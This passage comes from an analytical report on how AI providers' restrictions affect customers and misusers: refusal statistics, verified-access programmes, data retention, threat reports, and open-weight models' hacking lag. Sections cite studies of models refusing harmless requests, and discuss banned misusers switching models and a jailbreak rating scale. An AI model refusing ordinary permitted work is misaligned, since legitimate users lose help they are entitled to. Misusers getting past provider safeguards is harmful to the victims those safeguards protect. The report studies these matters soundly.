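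The change to the data retention rule is therefore the best evidence here that the threat of losing customers can change a provider's rules. Regulated companies were already refusing to use the model, and a competitor was about to offer them a powerful one on better terms. Neither pressure clearly applied to the biology blocks. But Anthropic didn't drop the retention rule entirely. The Stack pointed out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

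Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement also overstates the change. In November, 30-day retention was still the default for Mythos models, and Anthropic was still describing what customers could do "until EFS [the new system] is available". The company had aimed to make it broadly available in the autumn. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic's request form, warns that applying does not guarantee access. A company that Anthropic considers ineligible must still accept retention or use another model.

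It will be hard to judge from customers' later behaviour how much the retention change was worth to Anthropic, because the company also lowered a price that day. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), it made a 75% cut to the price of having Claude reuse information it has already processed. A bank that started using Fable in September might have done so for the lower price, the privacy or the better model.

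### Verified access for specialists

Better classifiers can't help virologists or penetration testers much, because their requests resemble dangerous ones. The provider needs to know who is asking, which is the purpose of verified access.

Anthropic was slow to offer this to biologists. At launch it planned to admit a small number of researchers, and in August it still called an access programme one of its highest priorities, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. IntuitionLabs reported that the Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only in September. By November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

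In outline, a drug company applies by explaining who it is and what research it does. Anthropic then vets the company and decides whether to admit it. If admitted, the company can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards that allow more professional work. Other restrictions may still apply. Under the plan Anthropic announced in June, verified biologists would get a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards.

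OpenAI gives more detail about what it checks in its own biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Before giving them a less restricted service, OpenAI considers how they are governed and what biosafety and security controls they have. Security matters because a verified account would be especially valuable to a thief. These conditions favour established institutions over a new company with three employees, even if the new company's research is just as legitimate.

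Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity customers, while Anthropic's was pending. Through its programme, OpenAI gives selected security defenders hacking-related capabilities that it withholds from the public. Axios observed that this lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

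By August, vetted defenders could use Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three levels of access, all including Mythos, so that security teams could apply for the level that suited their work. Anthropic also lets business customers outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Because Anthropic controls the risk by limiting what the product does, it doesn't have to verify that each customer is a security specialist.

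Verified access can be worth more to a specialist than switching. Suppose the provider blocks 60% of a company's work and the fallback does it half as well. The company gets $70,000 of value a month if it accepts the fallback, and $93,000 if it routes the blocked work to the substitute. If verification removed all the blocks, it would get the full $100,000, which the substitute can't match while the original provider has the better model.

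But a company that waits for approval without routing its work elsewhere loses $23,000 a month, and one that sets up a second supplier may keep using it. Verification doesn't tie a customer to one provider either, because a defender approved by both OpenAI and Anthropic can choose between two strong models. A blogger on bubbles.town enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme, then applied for Anthropic's, and found the two similar.

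The retention rule can still apply to verified customers. In November, Anthropic let eligible members of its cyber programme keep zero data retention on Mythos 5.2 if they already had it, but did not mention the same exemption for life scientists. A drug company might therefore get past the biology classifier but still be unable to send the model its unpublished research, because Anthropic would keep a copy for 30 days.

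## How many customers leave because of restrictions

Nobody appears to have published how many customers have left an AI provider because of its restrictions. Anthropic loosened several of Fable 5's restrictions after customers complained, but complaints don't show how many customers left. Studies of how much people dislike refusals and payment data on how many businesses buy from each provider together suggest that refusals annoy people a great deal but that few businesses stop paying a provider because of them. However, neither isolates the departures that refusals caused.

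### Complaints about filtering

In late 2025, Awan and colleagues asked chat users to describe the most frustrating limitation of AI models in their own words. Of the 170 answers, 38 (22.4%) mentioned invented facts and 26 (15.3%) mentioned censorship, including refusals of harmless requests and blocks on creative writing. ChatGPT and Claude drew a disproportionate share of the censorship complaints.

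The researchers sorted the answers into themes without an independent check and treat the counts as rough. About 80% of the respondents used a chatbot daily or almost daily, so they probably met more refusals than most people.

A frustrated user may also stay. In the survey, 20% of the 69 people who paid for ChatGPT said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. The survey did not include the same question about stricter filtering.

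Of the people surveyed, Grok's users come closest to having chosen a provider for its permissiveness. They rated content policy highest among nine possible reasons for using Grok, at 3.69 out of 5. Their average satisfaction was only 3.50, compared with 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for ChatGPT, but just 26 people rated Grok, so the gap could be due to chance. Only six respondents had switched to Grok from another main model, five of them from ChatGPT. Since 82% of respondents used at least two models, many of those who wanted Grok's looser rules probably kept another chatbot as well.

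### Votes against refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on answers he had held back for testing. It distinguished ethical refusals, where the model declines because a request seems unsafe or improper, from technical refusals, where the model lacks something it needs, such as live data. It also identified disclaimers, where the model states a concern but still tries to help.

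| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. After adjusting for the models involved and for answer features such as length, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. Users therefore seem to dislike a refusal more when the model says it won't help than when it says it can't.

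About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag as unsafe, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably false positives, although the filter can miss harmful prompts. In users' comparisons, they won 7% of the time, while ethical refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time. Longer refusals, which often gave reasons or alternatives, won more often.

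These effects are large for each refusal but small for a typical user. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers, so a model that refused at that rate would lose about one percentage point of its overall win rate (2.7% × 37 points). If a model refused 20% of a security firm's prompts, it would lose more than seven points by the same calculation.

Pasch warns that Arena users are self-selected, and his data predate current models. Voting against a refusal is also much easier than moving to another provider. The votes are good evidence that refusals irritate users, but they can't show whether anyone would switch providers as a result.

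Later research supports parts of this result, but none of it repeats the analysis on current models. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a separate user experiment, found that users reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance, in which the model gives some of the help requested. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether users thought its behaviour was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. This may help explain the appeal of a fallback, which also gives the customer something.

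Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same website, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect which model people prefer. They found that proprietary models refused more but still held larger market shares because their answers were better. They also found that weaker open models competed well for risky prompts. This fits partial exit, in which users choose a laxer model only for the prompts that a stricter one refuses. But the market shares come from a statistical model of people's votes, so they don't account for contracts or engineering costs.

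A company that chooses a supplier by having one AI model grade another's answers may also underestimate how much its users will dislike ethical refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI models acting as judges rated these refusals much more favourably than people did.

### What OpenRouter's users chose

OpenRouter is a commercial model router, so its traffic shows what developers choose when switching is very easy. Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the platform fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and that DeepSeek had taken a clear lead.

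A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that customers left. If total traffic had doubled over those months, from 100 units to 200, the three companies' traffic would have grown from 55 units to 66. Their traffic would have shrunk only if the total grew by less than about 67%. In *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast about Fradkin's research on demand for these models, Benzell and Fradkin discuss how some new models take users from older ones while others bring in new users, and how some apps use several models at once.

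Restrictions on Fable 5 can't explain much of the fall either, because Anthropic released the model only on 9 June. Older restrictions could have contributed, and roleplay is the best place to look for their effect. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, summarising OpenRouter's own 2025 report, says roleplay made up 80% of DeepSeek's traffic on the platform that November, while programming made up 60% of Anthropic's. He attributes DeepSeek's position to price, since people won't pay business rates for entertainment. But Anthropic bans erotic chats, so some of those users may have chosen DeepSeek for its rules, though traffic totals can't show how many.

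Most models on OpenRouter also lost 60–70% of their users within the first month, according to Tunguz. Claude 4 Sonnet kept 40–50%, while DeepSeek's R1 kept only 25–35%, although it was far cheaper to use than most proprietary models. With turnover this high, a few extra departures after refusals would be very hard to detect.

### What businesses paid for

The financial technology company Ramp tracks card and invoice payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. They include relatively many small companies and technology companies, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese news report. Ramp publishes the share of these businesses that pay each AI company.

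| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Claude suffered outages during the spring |
| May | 41% | 39% | Last month before Fable 5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Fable 5 was available for only a few days |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Fable 5 returned and its price changed |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Average token prices fell 21% in a month |

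The April figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, and the May figures from a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Both companies apparently gained about seven points in one month, probably because Ramp revised its series, so the April figures are not safe to compare with the later ones.

Anthropic's share kept rising from May onwards. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows a gain of 1.4 percentage points in June, when OpenAI's share barely moved. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* shows a further gain of 1.1 points in July, the first full month in which customers could use Fable 5. If a large proportion of Anthropic's customers had left over the new restrictions, its share should have fallen.

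These are net figures, so a smaller number of departures could still have gone unnoticed. If 2% of businesses stopped paying Anthropic in July and 3.1% started, the share would rise by the same 1.1 points. New buyers were still arriving. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September.

Grok's developer, which Ramp lists as SpaceXAI, has grown fastest recently, with the share of businesses paying it rising from 4% in July to 6.3% in October. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, attributes the growth to the company's coding product and a popular AI agent. Demand for looser rules could also produce such growth, but Kharazian's explanation seems more likely for businesses, because most of their AI spending comes from engineering teams.

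Businesses' low use of Fable 5 is the clearest possible sign of resistance to restrictions. In its first month back, the model made up 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending. Ramp blamed Fable's price, which was twice Sol's. Later in August, Сизов quoted Kharazian as blaming both the price and data-retention requirements. In the Ukrainian translation, Kharazian attributes those requirements to regulators, but the 30-day retention rule was Anthropic's own.

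Either way, these customers didn't have to leave Anthropic. A bank that could not accept the retention rule could keep using an older Claude model, so Anthropic would lose some Fable sales but not the customer.

### Revenue is weaker evidence

Revenue would register a customer that stayed but bought less, which customer counts miss, but Сизов points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published financial accounts ahead of its planned stock market listing. In August, IT之家 described Anthropic's growth this year as still very rapid. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI's sales to businesses had overtaken its sales to consumers.

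Ramp's spending data are more specific but cover only its own customers. According to Kharazian, those customers' spending on tokens grew by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI in October. Slow growth at Anthropic could mean that customers were moving work away, or that they were using Claude more but paying less per token. Rapid growth would not rule out departures, because sales to programmers can rise while biologists leave.

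Spending is also concentrated among a few customers. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If those large buyers were all the same size and one in ten left Anthropic, the company could lose about 8% of its revenue, while its share of paying businesses would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Losing a few large customers could therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue substantially but barely change Ramp's count.

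### Other reasons to move

In October, the Indian newspaper Mint listed several reasons why OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic, including that some Claude users were put off by Fable 5's guardrails. Another was that Claude Code's popularity in the spring had left Anthropic short of computing power, with frequent outages. Companies worried about rising costs had also found that they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks, and were using cheap Chinese open-weight models for some of them. Mint did not estimate how many customers each reason affected.

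Price is the best-supported reason for switching. In the spring, before Fable 5 came out, Kharazian named three threats to Anthropic's lead, none of them a restriction on use, The Decoder reported: its dependence on expensive models, outages and declining quality, and the cost of processing images with its then-newest model. In August, the Financial Times described a price war in which both American companies released cheaper models, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

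Customers also switch providers because of new models. Сизов writes that businesses are willing to switch back and forth as each company releases one, and quotes Kharazian as saying that developers increasingly chose GPT-5.6 Sol. A security firm that moved to Sol in July might have been escaping Fable's cyber classifier, or it might have preferred a good model at half the price.

US export controls, which took Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July, also make the June and July data harder to interpret. Customers who moved their Fable work during those 19 days did so because the model was unavailable, not because of Anthropic's own rules. The blogger Zvi complained in *AI #175* that the government had set a precedent for ordering a model offline at 90 minutes' notice.

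The June figures therefore include only a few days in which customers could run into Fable's own restrictions. July's are hard to interpret because some customers who found a substitute during the suspension may have kept using it, which would look like a delayed reaction to the restrictions. The model also returned with a stricter cyber classifier, and Anthropic changed its price several times that month. Zvi mentions a free week after its return, so the spending data may omit some use.

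The strongest claim that a restriction drove customers away concerns data retention. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who said that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day rule and that the industry "totally rejected it". He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, so he is well placed to know, but readers can't check his account. Forlini also reports growing interest in models that companies run themselves, but doesn't say how many customers had left. A company can also reject Fable 5 while still paying for other Claude models.

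### Why partial exit barely shows

Ramp's count doesn't separate customers who move only some of their work elsewhere from satisfied ones, because both still pay the original provider. The best evidence of such partial moves is spending on what Ramp calls model-serving platforms, which sell access to many companies' models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp found that 96.4% of these platform users also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

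Only about 0.2% of AI-spending businesses (3.6% of 5.8%) therefore used a model-serving platform without paying either company, and some of them may never have been customers of either. The platforms' users also spent much more on AI, with a median of $248 per employee in June, compared with $10.59 for the median AI-spending business. They seem to be adding models rather than replacing their main supplier.

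Ramp's data can't show why companies add other AI providers. Many probably want lower prices, and others may want a model that answers requests that Claude refuses. The figures also miss companies that download an open-weight model and run it on hardware they already own, as Hugging Face did, because that creates no new payment to an AI provider.

Partial exit is also hard to see in revenue figures, because the provider was earning little or nothing from the tasks it refused. If it sends those tasks to a fallback model instead, it loses a little revenue when customers move them. Suppose 3% of a customer's work goes to a fallback that costs half as much as the full model, making up about 1.5% of the customer's bill. If one customer in five moved that work to another provider, total revenue would fall by about 0.3%. A 21% monthly fall in average token prices, like the one Kharazian found in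 October, would easily hide that change.

### Data that would isolate refusals

A company that routes requests between providers could most directly measure how often customers switch providers because of a refusal. Its logs would have to record each refusal and where the customer sent the same task next. Customers also retry tasks elsewhere after ordinary bad answers, so a researcher would need to compare refused tasks with similar ones that the first model answered. If customers sent 30% of the refused tasks to another provider within a day, but only 5% of the answered ones, refusals would account for roughly 25 of those 30 percentage points. The researcher could also use the logs to check whether those customers later moved work that had not been refused.

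A provider can't tell from its own logs how many customers leave because of restrictions. It can see that a customer has stopped sending virology questions, for example, but not whether the customer took them to another provider, gave up or finished the project.

A provider can, however, see which customers cancel. Comparing customers who meet many refusals with those who meet few would be misleading, because the two groups, such as security firms and law firms, differ in many other ways. Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier offers a better test, because it sharply reduced blocks in one field. Suppose that after the update, monthly cancellations fell from 4% to 2.5% among biology customers and from 2% to 1.8% among other customers. Subtracting the 0.2-point drop among other customers from the 1.5-point drop among biology customers suggests that the update kept about 1.3% of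 biology customers from leaving each month, provided that nothing else changed for them at the same time.

Comparing borderline requests could give even clearer evidence. If a safety classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above a cutoff, requests just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, but the classifier blocks only those above it. If customers whose requests scored just above the cutoff later spent less than those whose requests scored just below it, the blocks would be the likely cause. Anthropic and OpenAI could run this test if they keep the scores, but they may not have them for customers with zero data retention, some of whom are especially likely to leave over a provider's rules.

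## What happens to misusers who are blocked or banned

Displacement occurs when a use that one provider has blocked continues elsewhere. It matters far more for rules against misuse than for false positives, because the harm a rule was meant to prevent still happens when a criminal switches providers. If a drug developer blocked by mistake switches, the research still gets done and the first provider loses a little business at most.

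How much harm a block prevents depends on how many misusers carry on elsewhere and how well they do there. Let N be the number of blocked attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, d the share of them that continue elsewhere, and r the success rate there as a fraction of the rate with the original model. The block prevents the equivalent of

N × (1 − d × r)

successful attempts. Suppose a provider blocks 1,000 attempts that would have succeeded. If 70% continue elsewhere at half the success rate, misusers still succeed 350 times, so the block prevents the equivalent of 650. The numbers are only illustrative. "Elsewhere" can mean another hosted model, an open-weight model or no model at all, since scammers managed without chatbots for a long time.

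A block is futile only if nearly every misuser continues and does about as well as before. There is very little evidence on how many continue. There is more on how well they do afterwards, which varies a great deal between tasks.

### Who the providers banned

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports on misuse that they found and stopped. From February 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scammers, hackers and covert influence operations. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

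Some of these groups used several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently intended for other models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the adversaries in that report typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their plans with other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

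These groups were already dividing their work between models before OpenAI banned them, so this isn't displacement. But a group that already uses a second model has less to set up after a ban, so d is probably high for such groups.

A banned group may also come back to the same provider. OpenAI had acted against the Russian operation before and described the new activity as recidivism. Other misusers use someone else's access. Anthropic found that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The value of r was 1 while the key worked, because the attackers were still using the same model.

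Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models in that period, a case of distillation. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Fable's stricter safeguards may have deterred misusers, but the model had been generally available for only about two of the nine months. Misusers may also have found the less restricted Claude models good enough. If so, some of the displacement was from one Claude model to another, where Anthropic could still detect it.

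### Why threat reports can't measure displacement

A provider sees only the traffic on its own models. OpenAI acknowledged this in June 2025, when it called itself "only one part of the world of AI". If a banned group goes quiet, the provider can't tell whether it has given up, switched to another model, or returned unrecognised. Providers know that a group has returned only if it leaves enough clues for them to identify it again.

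Providers also choose which cases to publish, and each has a commercial reason to publish those in which its enforcement worked. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. Even the larger set of 832 accounts includes only those that Anthropic's safeguards or investigators caught.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant investigates from the victim's side, so it can study an attack whichever model the attacker used. But the evidence left on a victim's network may not show which model that was, or whether another provider had already banned the attacker.

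Providers could better estimate how many banned misusers continue elsewhere by comparing records. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matched identifying details for 200 banned groups and found 80 of them using another of the three companies' models a month after the ban. That would mean at least 40% had continued. The true share could be much higher, because the count would miss anyone running an open-weight model privately.

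### How well misusers do elsewhere

Weaker models are often good enough for scams and propaganda. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that misusers were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster" rather than gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. Many models can write fluent messages in a foreign language, so r is close to 1 for a scammer who needs only that.

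It can be close to 1 for some hacking tasks too. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate one exploit. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (an open-weight model from Moonshot AI) found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

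Anthropic was trying to get the export controls lifted, so it stood to benefit from this result. The test also covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about harder ones. But for the tasks tested, blocking Fable would have stopped only the misusers who didn't try another model.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that takes this into account. One of its four criteria is capability gain, meaning how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do. A jailbreak scores low on this criterion when r is close to 1. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the technique enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

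Open-weight models do less well on longer attacks. Vals AI tested several of them on breaking into simulated company networks. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of WIRED's reporting, gives the results for an open-weight DeepSeek model and for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme. The table converts these scores and the results of Anthropic's test into rough values of r, then applies the formula to 1,000 blocked attempts, of which 70% continue elsewhere.

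| Test | Restricted model | Open-weight model | r | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the Fable 5 dispute | Found by Fable 5 | Same ones found by Kimi K2.7 | 1 | 300 |
| Vals, all objectives | 81% | 73% | 0.90 | 370 |
| Vals, harder network only | 27 of 31 | 21 of 31 | 0.78 | 460 |

The Vals figures could overstate r, because they count objectives reached rather than attacks completed. An attacker who reaches 21 of 31 objectives may still fail to get the data he wants.

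The gap is widest for writing exploits, the code that turns a vulnerability into a break-in. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Claude Code at spotting one common type of flaw. But Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that Mythos stood out for producing working exploits at scale, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". British and American government testers later reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they tested how far each model could get in exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the work, and it did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

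An attacker who keeps trying can succeed more often than a model's score on one attempt suggests, and open-weight models are cheap enough to run repeatedly. Vals spent $2 to $3 on each DeepSeek attempt and $17 to $46 on each GPT-6 Sol attempt. Suppose the original model breaks into half of its targets on one try and the substitute breaks into a quarter. With three independent tries at each target, the substitute would break into about 58% (1 − 0.75³), compared with 50% for the original model's single try. Real attempts are seldom independent, though, because a model that lacks a skill the attack requires will fail at the same point every time. Each failure also gives the victim another chance to notice the attack.

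The attacker's own software and skill matter too. Dennison said that the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software that directs the model to the right parts of the code, rather than from the choice of model. Anthropic's study of banned accounts likewise found that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. A banned attacker keeps his software and can connect it to another model, although he has to test it again, as a legitimate customer would. Novices probably lose more by switching. Anthropic (2025) described criminals with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, and such people can't easily correct a weaker model's mistakes.

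### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of a restriction also depends on how soon an open-weight model will match the restricted one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January.

Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open-weight model. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores, a generous standard. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

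Epoch warns that both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking specifically. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test:

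- **Narrow tasks.** Models attempted 70 separate problems, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.
- **Simulated networks.** Models tried to carry out whole attacks by themselves. One took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

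AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well there might still fail against a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, and a determined attacker might tune them.

The lag may have grown since then. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the two estimates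 don't establish a trend.

### What a few months are worth

These figures support two opposite conclusions about restrictions. One is that a restriction inconveniences the provider's legitimate customers and only briefly postpones the harm. If open-weight models are five months behind, a patient misuser who can't use a restricted model in January can do the same thing privately with an open-weight model in June.

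The frontier keeps moving, so it's wrong to treat the lag as a single deadline. By June the provider may have a stronger model, which it can also restrict, so misusers would stay about five months behind if the lag holds steady. A restriction can keep them behind defenders who have access to the newest model, but they still become more dangerous over time because the free models keep improving.

AISI views the delay more favourably, as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, they would have fixed about 34% after four months and 52% after seven, so the three extra months would make a substantial difference.

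Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies before anyone else could buy it. A study summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduced compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms without access. The 13 companies disclosed about 120% more software flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. But Anthropic had chosen the companies, and the gain fell to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead. The study also counted disclosed flaws rather than prevented attacks.

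Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a public fix to locate the flaw, and an open-weight model can now help them exploit it quickly. Defenders who find flaws during the lag but distribute updates slowly could give attackers new opportunities.

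Some defenders will hardly use the time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, pointed out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, which had used an open-weight model in its own defence, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

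Sceptics also doubt that the restricted models are as dangerous as their developers claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 ran on servers where OpenAI could block requests and ban users, so its release is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download a model that strong.

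The months of delay seem most useful when defenders can fix something before attackers catch up, as they can with software. They help much less against scams and propaganda, which weaker models can already produce well and no patch can prevent. For biological weapons, the delay could be longer or shorter than for hacking. AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its results to other fields.

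### What moving costs a misuser

Even if a good substitute exists, a banned misuser loses his accounts and any work stored in them, and has to find and test another model. If this takes two weeks, a scam network that operates all year loses about 4% of its working time. The same delay could ruin an attack that depends on exploiting a flaw before the victim fixes it.

A ban can also come too late. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. If a provider takes days to notice, its ban may protect only later victims.

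Criminals can't easily become independent of the big providers. Security Affairs, reporting on Google's February 2026 findings, explained that most criminals can't build their own models and rely on established services. Xanthorox, a tool its sellers advertised as a private AI for crime, actually ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source products, so the commercial providers could still cut off part of the service. Open-weight models offer more independence, but the misuser has to buy hardware or rent it from a company that may have its own rules.

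Switching providers can also expose a misuser. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company defends against fraudulent new accounts and monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse. Providers also share information with one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI then shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. When a banned group opens an account elsewhere, the new provider may already know about it.

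### What the provider stops seeing

When a misuser leaves, the provider can no longer see his activity, which can reveal a lot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to write and polish internal work reports, which described how they tried to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whose accounts of his tactics helped investigators find matching online activity against dissidents and critics of China around the world. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations that a Russian espionage group had targeted. If these people had used open-weight models on their own machines, neither company would have learned this from its logs.

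Losing this information can reduce a block's benefit. In the example of 1,000 attempts, if the provider's monitoring would have stopped 200 in time to prevent the harm, 800 would succeed without the block. With the block, 350 would succeed elsewhere, so it would prevent 450 successes rather than 650. If the substitute were as good as the original, 700 would succeed elsewhere and the block would prevent only 100. If, in that case, monitoring could have stopped 400 of the original attempts, the block would lead to 100 more successes than having no block.

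Providers can usually block a request and keep watching the account. Many misusers stay after a block because they want the model for other tasks. The provider then sees part of the operation, as OpenAI did when it read the Russian group's video prompts but not what other models made from them. A provider loses the most when it drives a misuser away entirely over a task that any free model can do, because the harm continues and the provider no longer has a chance to warn the victims.

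## What customer exit means for a provider that sets strict rules alone

A provider that blocks misuse loses sales and annoys customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from it, such as the intended victims of a scam. If its competitors haven't adopted the same rule, customers who dislike it can switch to them. The provider then has to decide whether it can afford to keep the rule, and its competitors have to decide whether to copy it.

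### A game between two providers

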